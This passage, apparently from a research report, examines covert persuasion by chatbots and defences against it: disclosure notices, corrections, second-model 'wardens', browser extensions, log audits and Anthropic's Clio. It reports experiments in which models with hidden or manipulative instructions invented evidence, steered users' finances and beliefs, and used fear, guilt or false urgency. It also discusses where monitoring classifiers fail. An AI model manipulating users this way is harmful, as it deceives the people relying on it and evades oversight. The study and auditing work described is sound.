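Disclosure also depends on an honest deployer. The researchers wrote both the chatbot's instructions and the notice, so the two matched. But the gym could announce that its chatbot "helps you find the right plan", which would be true but leave out the annual contract. Requiring the gym to publish the instructions word for word would make this harder, but someone would still have to check that the chatbot actually used them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

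Deployers have little reason to disclose their intent voluntarily. Participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it than those who saw only the AI label. A campaign that disclosed its intent would lose half its persuasive effect and some of its reputation, while a rival that didn't would lose neither. Users might even come to assume that a chatbot without a notice had no agenda.

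If a model picked up a lean in training, there may be no instruction to publish, and the deployer may not know about the lean. A general admission that models can be biased is unlikely to help much. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed one group a notice saying that models can be biased, without naming a direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. Both of their warnings about bias against the participant's own party weakened persuasion significantly more than that notice did.

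Someone would have to find out which way the model leans before they could honestly give a warning like that, but the warnings in that experiment worked without anyone doing so. The researchers told Democrats that ChatGPT's training data favoured Republican sources and told Republicans the opposite about the same model. Both groups became more likely to see it as biased against them and more resistant to corrections that most economists would endorse. Among people who had strongly believed a misconception, 34.4% abandoned it after an ordinary conversation, compared with 22.1% after the stronger of the two warnings.

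## Later corrections, second opinions and other user-side tools

A correction can fully undo a chatbot's effect on someone's beliefs if the person receives it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The system prompt instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and, in three of the experiments, allowed it to invent evidence. Participants rated how true the theory was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

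The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o complied just as readily, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. On average, then, the truth had no advantage, but it more often produced large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

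### What the correction required

The researchers then corrected everyone they had assigned to the misleading conversations. They explained in writing that the AI might have used false information, and participants had to confirm they understood this. Then a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up 5.8 points lower than before the misleading conversation.

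The correction therefore reversed about 1.4 times the original effect, compared with the 0.4 used in the earlier table of rebuttals. Using 1.4 in the table's private-session column raises the share undone only from 0.005% to 0.018%, because the other steps that counter-speech needs still nearly always fail.

The researchers could skip those steps because they themselves had misled the participants. They knew whom to correct, gave the correcting model the full transcript and the first model's hidden instructions, and had the participants' attention within minutes. An outsider doesn't know that a private session took place, let alone which of its dozen or so checkable claims were false. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the rebuttal from that of the written notice, or show what a correction would achieve a month later.

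In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theory. But the share of people who would post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and chance could explain those increases. This is good for public debate but makes counter-speech harder, because friends can't respond to a new belief that someone keeps private.

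### Instructing the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the system prompt told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for a theory dropped to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at 11.0. GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When it complied, it still had about two thirds of the standard model's effect, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

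The fourth experiment again allowed invented evidence and compared newer models. When told to promote the theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, lowered belief by 14.0 points. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of its conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

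A provider can therefore build a model that mostly won't lie about conspiracy theories, even when a deployer tells it to. But users can't add this safeguard themselves, and a deployer who wants to mislead people is unlikely to put an accuracy instruction in the system prompt. Conspiracy theories are also an easy case, because an argument about a tram line can mislead without containing anything false.

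### Whether people learn to spot falsehoods themselves

A correction addresses one belief, so it would help if people also learned to recognise new falsehoods. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone.

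The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of a session fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, though that drop could be due to chance.

So participants gained no lasting skill, though it is less clear that they lost any. They all used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and they judged the new items at the end of a 40-minute session, when they may have been tired. The researchers had also removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so 21 points is a best case.

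### Help during the conversation

If people don't acquire the skill, they may need help while they are chatting. The table compares five kinds.

| Tool | What it reads | What it returns | Who runs it | Evidence against persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same chatbot for the opposing case | The conversation and the system prompt | A counter-argument | The provider and deployer | Indirect |
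| A second model | The conversation, but not the system prompt | Private advice or a rebuttal | Another provider, or the user | One small experiment with people, plus simulations |
| A browser extension | Text in the browser | Warnings, labels or highlights | Its developer, often on a server | Prototypes tested |
| A settings page | Saved notes and the system prompt | A list to inspect | The provider | Proposal, with indirect evidence |
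| Exporting the chat | The transcript, usually without the system prompt | Someone else's opinion | The user and a friend | Proposal, with indirect evidence |

### Asking for the opposing case

Asking the same chatbot for the other side is easy, but few people do it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging them towards risky financial decisions. About half saw warnings about its manipulative tactics. Even in that group, only 5.5% of messages asked for a balanced view or an alternative, and 1.1% asked for sources or proof. About 40% carried on without any resistance.

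A user who asks a chatbot only for the opposing case may swap one slanted impression for another. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot arguing against people's views shifted their opinions more than one that agreed with them or one that gave both sides.

Starting again in a different app is a better check on a deployer's influence. In the second conspiracy experiment, standard GPT-4o both misled people and corrected them, and only its instructions changed. The gym's customer could therefore escape the gym's instructions by pasting the chatbot's claims into an ordinary chatbot. This would work even if both chatbots used the same model, though any bias from training would remain.

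### A second model as adviser

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately advises the user. The warden can't block the first model's replies. The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

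The warden also raised false alarms. In the hiring task, it often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Across the tasks, its presence made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow an honest AI to the right decision. Suppose that spoiling a good decision is as bad as preventing a bad one is good, and that a share $m$ of conversations has a hidden goal. The warden does more good than harm only if

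$$35.0\,m > 8.6\,(1-m),$$

which means that $m$ must exceed about 20%. Few people's conversations are likely to be that bad, so it would make more sense to switch a warden on for a large purchase than to leave it running all day. The 8.6 points may overstate the harm, though. When a coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden usually offered it particular files instead, which was hardly a mistake.

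The warden doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches. In simulations where other models played the users, the manipulating model succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weaker warden and 10.8% with an equally capable one. A weaker, cheaper model might therefore provide most of the protection, though no single simulated user was a good guide to how real people decide.

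A second model is less useful when both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when the models are accurate overall. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

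*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how closely the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini moved together, and found an average correlation of 0.77. For people, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ forecasters make errors of the same size and every pair of them has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as good as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. For three models at 0.77, that is about 1.2. For three people at 0.2, it is about 2.1.

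These results matter less when a chatbot is following a hidden instruction than when the problem is a shared misconception or a bias from training. A user who checks the gym's chatbot against an ordinary one has a reasonable chance of finding out about cheaper monthly plans, but a lower chance of correcting a myth about exercise that both models learned from the same websites.

### Browser extensions

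In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a prototype extension that checks a chat for flattery, favouritism towards a brand and three other manipulative patterns. When it detects one, a cartoon dog barks and a short warning appears. The researchers tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that used all five patterns.

People without help followed 71.7% of the chatbot's slanted suggestions, compared with 53.7% for people who saw warnings they could dismiss. Half of those without help chose a more expensive, worse-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw these warnings. Making people type a reply to each warning didn't clearly help. Each version had only 30 participants, so these figures are rough. The warnings worked without making people noticeably better at identifying manipulation. Across the study, 80%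 of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although a button for this was always available.

Judged against the researchers' script, the software caught about 87% of the manipulative replies but also flagged about 25% of the ordinary ones. Over a third of the replies in the experiment were manipulative. If only one reply in 20 were, about one alarm in six would be correct, and users would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

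Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from the manipulating model's plan. Their interface named the tactic in each reply, highlighted the relevant words and explained the hidden aim. Belief moved 3.3 points towards that aim, compared with 15.3 without the interface. A real extension would not have access to such a plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a model's labels hardly matched theirs. The interface also included a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, so the labels may not account for all of the reduction.

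Other extensions help people check facts. *PageGuide* (2026) describes one that highlights the passages on a web page that support an AI's answer, which raised people's accuracy in verifying answers from 65% to 77%. The evidence has to be on a web page, though, and no page will show whether a particular tenant's landlord plans to sell. Labelling an answer with the chatbot's confidence or its sources has less effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such labels on 5,151 people. The labels had small effects on how accurate an answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

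Relatively few people use the more serious tools. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists and fact-checkers that is part of a plugin with over 140,000 users. Desktop browser extensions also can't read conversations in phone apps.

Any extension that reads chats can also copy them, including one installed to guard against hidden persuasion. The security firm Koi found eight extensions, including an ad blocker and a "browser guard", that were collecting people's conversations with chatbots. Together they had more than eight million users. The most popular one advertised AI protection among its features, TechSpot reports, and switching its features off didn't stop the collection.

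Running the detector on the user's own computer would avoid sharing the chat with another company. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely downloadable model partly for this reason, but their prototype ran it on a server. The model has 70 billion parameters, too many for most laptops. Smaller models may miss more. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) found that open models such as Llama 3 were weak at spotting subtle tricks like equivocation, where a word changes meaning partway through an argument. The warden simulations had more encouraging results for weak models, but they measured decisions rather than whether the model identified the right tactic.

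### Showing the instructions, or showing a friend

A settings page could show users a chatbot's system prompt and the notes it has saved about them. The system prompt would probably be more useful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved persuasion with an intent disclosure that quoted the chatbot's instructions. Personal information added little to persuasion in the *Science* experiments, and Wachowiak and colleagues found no clear benefit from it either.

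But their participants couldn't dismiss that notice for ten seconds, while a settings page helps only people who open it. When Smith and colleagues tested an early design on 12 people, hardly anyone used a detailed panel that was always visible beside the chat, so a page two menus away would presumably get even less use.

A user can export a private conversation by copying the transcript and sending it to a friend, who can then answer the exact claims. If someone else is certain to see the claim and any answer is certain to reach the user, and the other private-session figures in the earlier table stay the same, the share undone rises from 0.005% to 5%. That is not far below the figure for a television advertisement, but it applies only to people who export. If one user in 100 does so, the average across all users is 0.05%.

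The friend would have a harder job than the correcting model in the conspiracy experiments, because that model also had the hidden instructions. The newer models in those experiments wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, which is a lot for a friend to check as a favour. But a friend can take an evening to look things up, so they don't need the speed that helped AI beat elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They may also know that the user always regrets annual contracts. A short answer may be enough, since Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* that replies of half the usual length worked about as well.

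Exporting a chat can also compromise privacy, since the transcript may contain details about the user's health or about other people who never agreed to share them. Users can also donate exported chats to researchers, who can look for patterns that one friend would miss. Either way, users need a reason to export a chat, and a customer who is happy with the gym's advice is unlikely to forward it to anyone. The customer may become suspicious only after signing the contract.

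## Auditing real conversations and test conversations

If the gym's customers don't suspect its chatbot, someone else has to check it. A conversation audit is a systematic check of chatbot conversations for a defined kind of influence. Auditors can read logs of real conversations or pose as users in test conversations. Logs show what happened to real people, but few auditors can get them. Almost anyone can run a test, though a tester has no history with the chatbot and no real decision to make.

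### How providers review their logs

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and other automated tools flag content that may break OpenAI's rules, and users can report problems. Staff may then review the flagged content, and OpenAI can warn the user or restrict their account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that, for threats of violence, trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. Users can appeal, and OpenAI notifies the police of imminent and credible threats.

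Both documents are mainly about users who break the rules. When a chatbot manipulates someone in a private session, the user is the target, so closing their account would punish the wrong person. The provider would need to act against the deployer or change the model. OpenAI's closest sanction is restricting access to particular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people can set up for others.

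Log review is harder when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are manipulative, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then have about 10,100 flagged conversations to check, of which only 90 are manipulative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not manipulative | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
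| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Reviewers would read about 112 flagged conversations to find each manipulative one. At five minutes per conversation, they would need about 840 hours to read all the flagged conversations, including the private chats of 9,999 people who were wrongly flagged. For half the alerts to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary conversation in 11,000. The prototype browser extension that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested flagged about one ordinary reply in four.

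A second classifier could check the first one's alerts. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain, so about 45% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But models often make the same mistakes, and both might well wrongly flag a heated debate that the user had asked for.

The ten missed conversations are even harder to find. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. A provider therefore can't easily tell whether its classifier catches 90% of manipulation or 50%. It could plant conversations it knows to be manipulative and count how many the classifier flags, but this would only test for kinds of manipulation the provider had already thought of.

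Manipulation is much easier for reviewers to find if it comes from one deployer. Suppose all 100 manipulative conversations were among the 1,000 on the gym's chatbot. The classifier would flag about 9.9% of the gym's conversations, compared with 1% elsewhere, and reviewers could then read the gym's system prompt. A slight lean from training would be spread across every deployer and produce no such cluster.

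### Catching people who use chatbots to write propaganda

Providers have published many successful investigations of influence operations, in which people use a chatbot to write material for a public audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that OpenAI banned, both probably run from China. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Investigators matched ChatGPT's output to posts on X and found that few people had responded to the posts.

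OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed research institute in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had used classifiers and bulk analysis of conversations to find an operator who sold influence campaigns to clients and ran more than a hundred fake social media accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The radio station WDBO reports that nine of them were influence operations and quotes Anthropic as saying that it may see an operation "while the operation is still being built". Social media companies can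 detect one only after the posts begin to circulate.

But a provider sees only part of most operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operations are rarely limited to one platform and sometimes use several companies' models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are.

One of the two kinds of evidence in these investigations was what the operators typed. The Russian operators told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their nationality, and one of the Chinese groups uploaded a report on its own strategy. A deployer's system prompt could provide similar evidence about private sessions, and a provider has far fewer prompts to read than conversations. But a prompt may state only a goal and look harmless. When Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal and told it not to deceive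 anyone, it still used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies about public policy.

The other kind of evidence was public, since OpenAI could see how many people had viewed or answered the posts on X. For a private session, investigators would have only the log, which may not show that a user changed their mind, because the user may just say thank you and leave.

### What outsiders can read

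Researchers outside the provider mostly depend on people who donate their chats. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories that 300 ChatGPT users had requested under European data-protection law. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the same histories to study what ChatGPT had saved in its memory about these people. Donated histories can show a chatbot adapting to one person across many conversations. But the donors were regular ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, and a covert campaign that reached one user in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of missing all 300 of them.

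*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. The researchers excluded very short conversations and roleplay unconnected to the user's real life, which left 145. The transcripts didn't include each character's settings, so if a character pushed a particular opinion, the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform was responsible or the user had asked for an opinionated friend.

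Donors also choose what to share. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collected logs from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, some of whom journalists had referred to the researchers. These logs can show how such conversations develop, but not how common they are. Surveys about harm can undercount covert persuasion, because people who never noticed it have no reason to respond.

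Vetted researchers could avoid both problems if a provider let them study a random sample of logs under strict confidentiality rules. But if the provider chose the researchers and approved their questions, it could steer them away from embarrassing findings.

Other researchers may also be unable to check the results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes 24 example conversations and only measurements from the rest, because the UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow its researchers to share persuasion transcripts with third parties. The institute has this policy because transcripts often contain personal data, and because people could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train more persuasive models. The training risk would apply to almost any good collection of manipulative conversations, even with every name removed.

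### When the persuasion happened in public

Outsiders had much better access to the University of Zurich's covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView because its AI-written comments appeared in public threads. After the experiment became known, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in all 1,532 archived comments.

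About 43% of the comments gave the writer an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI account can't have had. Three quarters cited outside sources, and 93% disagreed with the other person or corrected them. In earlier research, most human counter-arguments on the forum contained no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same threads, so part of the difference could come from the topics.

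The archive also doesn't show which model wrote each comment, or which comments the researchers had tailored to a user's inferred age, gender and politics. So outsiders could describe the tactics but couldn't tell whether personalisation had changed them.

Although the messages were public, the moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers contacted them after it ended. Still, other users could reply to the arguments throughout, and anyone could later check whether the personal stories posted from an account were consistent. If a chatbot had sent the same 1,532 messages in private sessions, nobody could have collected them without help from the provider or the users.

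### How many test conversations are enough

Auditors who can't get logs can talk to the chatbot themselves. If a behaviour occurs at random in a share $s$ of conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ tests is

$$1 - (1-s)^n.$$

Testing works much better for finding a deployer's standing instructions than for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs at the rate in the earlier example, 100 conversations in a million, an auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one case. But if the gym's chatbot hides its sales goal from everyone who asks about joining, one well-chosen test may be enough.

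After finding a reply, the auditor still has to decide whether it is an attempt to influence the user. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion that nobody had requested. They based opening questions on 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. A model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and five chatbots answered, both with and without an instruction to be persuasive. This produced 6,000 simulated conversations. Another model then checked the chatbots' replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

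Without the instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. This is much less surprising given that the list of techniques includes logic and evidence. "Logical appeal" was the most common, appearing in 69% of replies. It appeared more often in answers to questions from a forum for simple explanations (82%) than in answers about politics (76%). An explanation has to give reasons, so a measure that counts reasons as persuasion can't separate explaining from persuading. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message is persuasive. Popular human replies to the same Reddit posts also often contained a technique (63%).

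The mix of techniques is more informative. When the chatbots had an instruction to persuade, framing (presenting a subject from a particular angle) rose from about 34% of replies to 53%. Encouraging the user to reflect fell from 21% to 4%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot has such an instruction. One reply that uses framing would raise that probability only to

$$\frac{53}{53 + 34} \approx 61\%.$$

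Over 100 replies, though, the auditor would expect an instructed chatbot to use framing about 53 times and an uninstructed one about 34 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

This works only if the auditor asks both chatbots the same questions, because the topic also changes the mix. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health but 20% overall. An auditor who compared the gym's chatbot with one that answers tax questions might conclude that the gym had told its chatbot to flatter people, when the difference came from the topic.

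The labelling was also imperfect. Two human annotators agreed closely on common techniques but less well on rare ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled the replies, was also one of the five chatbots tested.

### Ten chatbots and extremist prompts

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that studies extremism, tested whether chatbots reinforce harmful beliefs. Two analysts discussed antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants with ten chatbots, playing people who were curious about extremist ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. Each conversation had at most ten prompts. The analysts scored about 1,800 replies from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that the reply clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or went further.

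The chatbots' scores differed widely on this measure, unlike their counts of persuasive techniques. Arya, the chatbot of the fringe social network Gab, scored 4 or more in 162 of its 180 replies. The other nine chatbots together scored that high in 54 of about 1,620 replies, or one in 30. Three companion chatbots produced 33 of those 54 replies, and ChatGPT and Claude produced none.

But each chatbot had only 18 conversations. Even if 15% of such conversations with ChatGPT contained a high-risk reply, a sample of 18 would have about a one in 20 chance of including none of them. The result for Arya is much more certain, since 90% of its replies were high-risk.

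The average score of the nine mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 on the first reply to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi, one of the companion chatbots, sometimes rejected an extremist claim at first and then adopted it by the end. An audit with only one question per conversation would have missed these changes. However, only the first two prompts were fixed, and after that the analysts could press harder where they noticed a weakness, so tougher questions may explain part of the rise. The analysts had also set up the companions as friends who were "edgy" and wouldn't judge, which may have made them more agreeable.

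These scores describe what the chatbots wrote. There was no real user to persuade, and Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how such conversations affect what people do.

### Whether manipulative tactics change minds

Akbulut and colleagues measured both the tactics and their effects on real people. They used a model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. When Gemini was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of these tactics, over three times the rate when it had only a covert goal. Yet people in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed or strengthened their views, or agreed to sign a petition.

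So the number of tactics did not predict the number of changed minds, at least on policy. The researchers didn't count tactics in the other two domains, finance and health, where the instruction to manipulate had more effect. In finance, more people became surer of the choice the model favoured, and in health, more people switched sides. An auditor who tests a chatbot on politics can't assume the results apply to its financial advice.

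People were less likely to change their minds or act when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their minds when it had disparaged others or encouraged distrust of the person's surroundings. The model may have used guilt on people who were already resisting, so the result doesn't show that guilt protects people from persuasion. The researchers also tested many associations without adjusting for the number of tests, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

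Guilt also seems to have backfired when people tried to persuade each other. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) labelled the strategies in 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. The strategies were only of limited help in predicting who donated, and appeals to guilt were associated with worse results. An audit that ranked chatbots by how often they used guilt could therefore put some of the less persuasive ones at the top.

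None of the eight tactics covers leaving out relevant facts, so a reply that argued for the tram line without mentioning the lost bus routes could score zero. The same reply would count as persuasive on the list Poungpeth and colleagues used, but so would nearly every other reply. To detect an omission, the auditor has to know what a fair answer would include. One way to find out is to ask the AI to argue each side in a separate conversation and check which facts appear in only one.

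### What a new test account can't show

A new test account has no saved memories and has never told the chatbot about a divorce or a sister's wedding. If the gym's chatbot uses the wedding only when a customer has mentioned one, an auditor who just asks about prices will never see that happen. Personal information added little to average persuasion in the *Science* experiments, so this gap may not matter much for most users. It matters more for someone who is lonely or unwell, and a test limited to ten prompts, like ISD's, can't reproduce six weeks of daily conversation.

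Simulated users may also skew test results. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative tactics were more common when a model played the participant, probably because real people respond differently. The rates in *Spontaneous Persuasion* may be inaccurate for the same reason.

One compromise is to give real people a chatbot that the researchers control. Besides donated chats, *When Chatbots Accommodate* used 386 transcripts from 110 people who talked every week for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions, and the researchers had both that history and the system prompt, which they had written. These transcripts show how GPT-4.1 behaves in the researchers' set-up, but the gym's chatbot could behave quite differently on the same model. To test the gym's chatbot itself, auditors would have to keep accounts open for weeks and give each one a consistent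 life story.

### When a provider audits itself

A provider can avoid most of these difficulties because it has the logs, the memories and the system prompts, but it also has an interest in the result. Google DeepMind's study tested Google's own model and reported that Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people when instructed to, so a provider's audit can produce unflattering results. The researchers published their test materials, so others can repeat the experiment. But the researchers chose which model, topics and tactics to test.

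Log reviews are harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic publish cases they caught, but outsiders can't see the conversations their classifiers missed. The conflict of interest is greatest when persuasion would benefit the provider. If ChatGPT's advice began to favour its advertisers, OpenAI would be both reviewing the logs and earning the advertising money. An outside tester could ask ChatGPT several hundred times to recommend an espresso machine and see whether one brand came up more often while its advertisements were running, but only OpenAI could find out how many real users had received the same advice.

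## Monitoring without reading individual conversations

OpenAI could use software to count how many people ChatGPT had steered towards one brand of espresso machine, and its staff would see only the totals, not the conversations. Anthropic has analysed conversations with its chatbot Claude in this way since 2024, using a system first called Clio and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### How Clio works

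*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. Suppose someone tells Claude their name, mentions their sister's wedding and asks whether an annual gym contract is worth the money.

1. A model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants. The answer is at most two sentences long and should leave out names, places and other identifying details. Here it might be that the user wanted advice on a gym contract.
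2. Another program converts each answer into 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts similar answers into groups.
3. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A stronger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
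5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Staff can then browse the groups, which Clio arranges from broad subjects to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects were already known, Clio put 94% under the right one of 20 headings, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. Part of the drop may have come from Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic examples of harmful conversations.

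Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several subjects sometimes left one out. A summary of a long chat about holiday plans could easily omit a political argument in the middle. These tests measured how well Clio identified what users wanted, which is probably easier than telling whether the chatbot manipulated them.

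Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by having a model rate text from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (could identify nobody). About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations scored 1 or 2, the scores they treat as private. After the first summary, the share fell to about 1.5%, and no final description scored below 4. The rating model was right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

Finding nothing private in the final descriptions is less reassuring if there were few descriptions to check. At 100 conversations per group, 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 descriptions. If each description had a 1 in 20 chance of leaking something private, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the 50 did. Claude also writes the descriptions it checks, so it might overlook the same detail twice.

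### Searching for abuse

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for people who break its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, staff used Clio on conversations about American politics. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, which Anthropic prohibited.

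So the privacy tests don't describe what happens to everyone whose conversations Clio analyzes. Another limit is that these searches were about what users did with Claude. A search for persuasion would need a set question about what Claude did to the user.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, design their own studies. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves. Some of the questions concerned Claude's behaviour. For example, Anthropic reports that the Oxford team found users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, though this doesn't show which caused which.

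Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that if researchers ask Claude to critique every conversation, it will find something to criticise in each one, however minor. A researcher who asked how Claude had manipulated each user would probably find manipulation everywhere. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

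Researchers can't catch such errors by rereading the conversations. The three teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic withdrew one question from Oxford's results.

The pilot also excluded business customers and anyone using Claude through the API, which deployers use to build their own chatbots on Anthropic's models. If the gym's chatbot ran on Claude, its conversations would be excluded. The outside researchers could learn how Claude behaves in Anthropic's own products, but not how it behaves under the gym's instructions.

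Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify people from the results. The team couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

### Why a minimum size isn't a guarantee

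Leaving out groups below a minimum size can fail to hide them. Suppose a study sorts 100 conversations by whether the user's frustration was low, medium or high, and reports that 70 were low and 29 were medium. If it leaves out the "high" category for being too small, a reader can still work out by subtraction that it contained one conversation.

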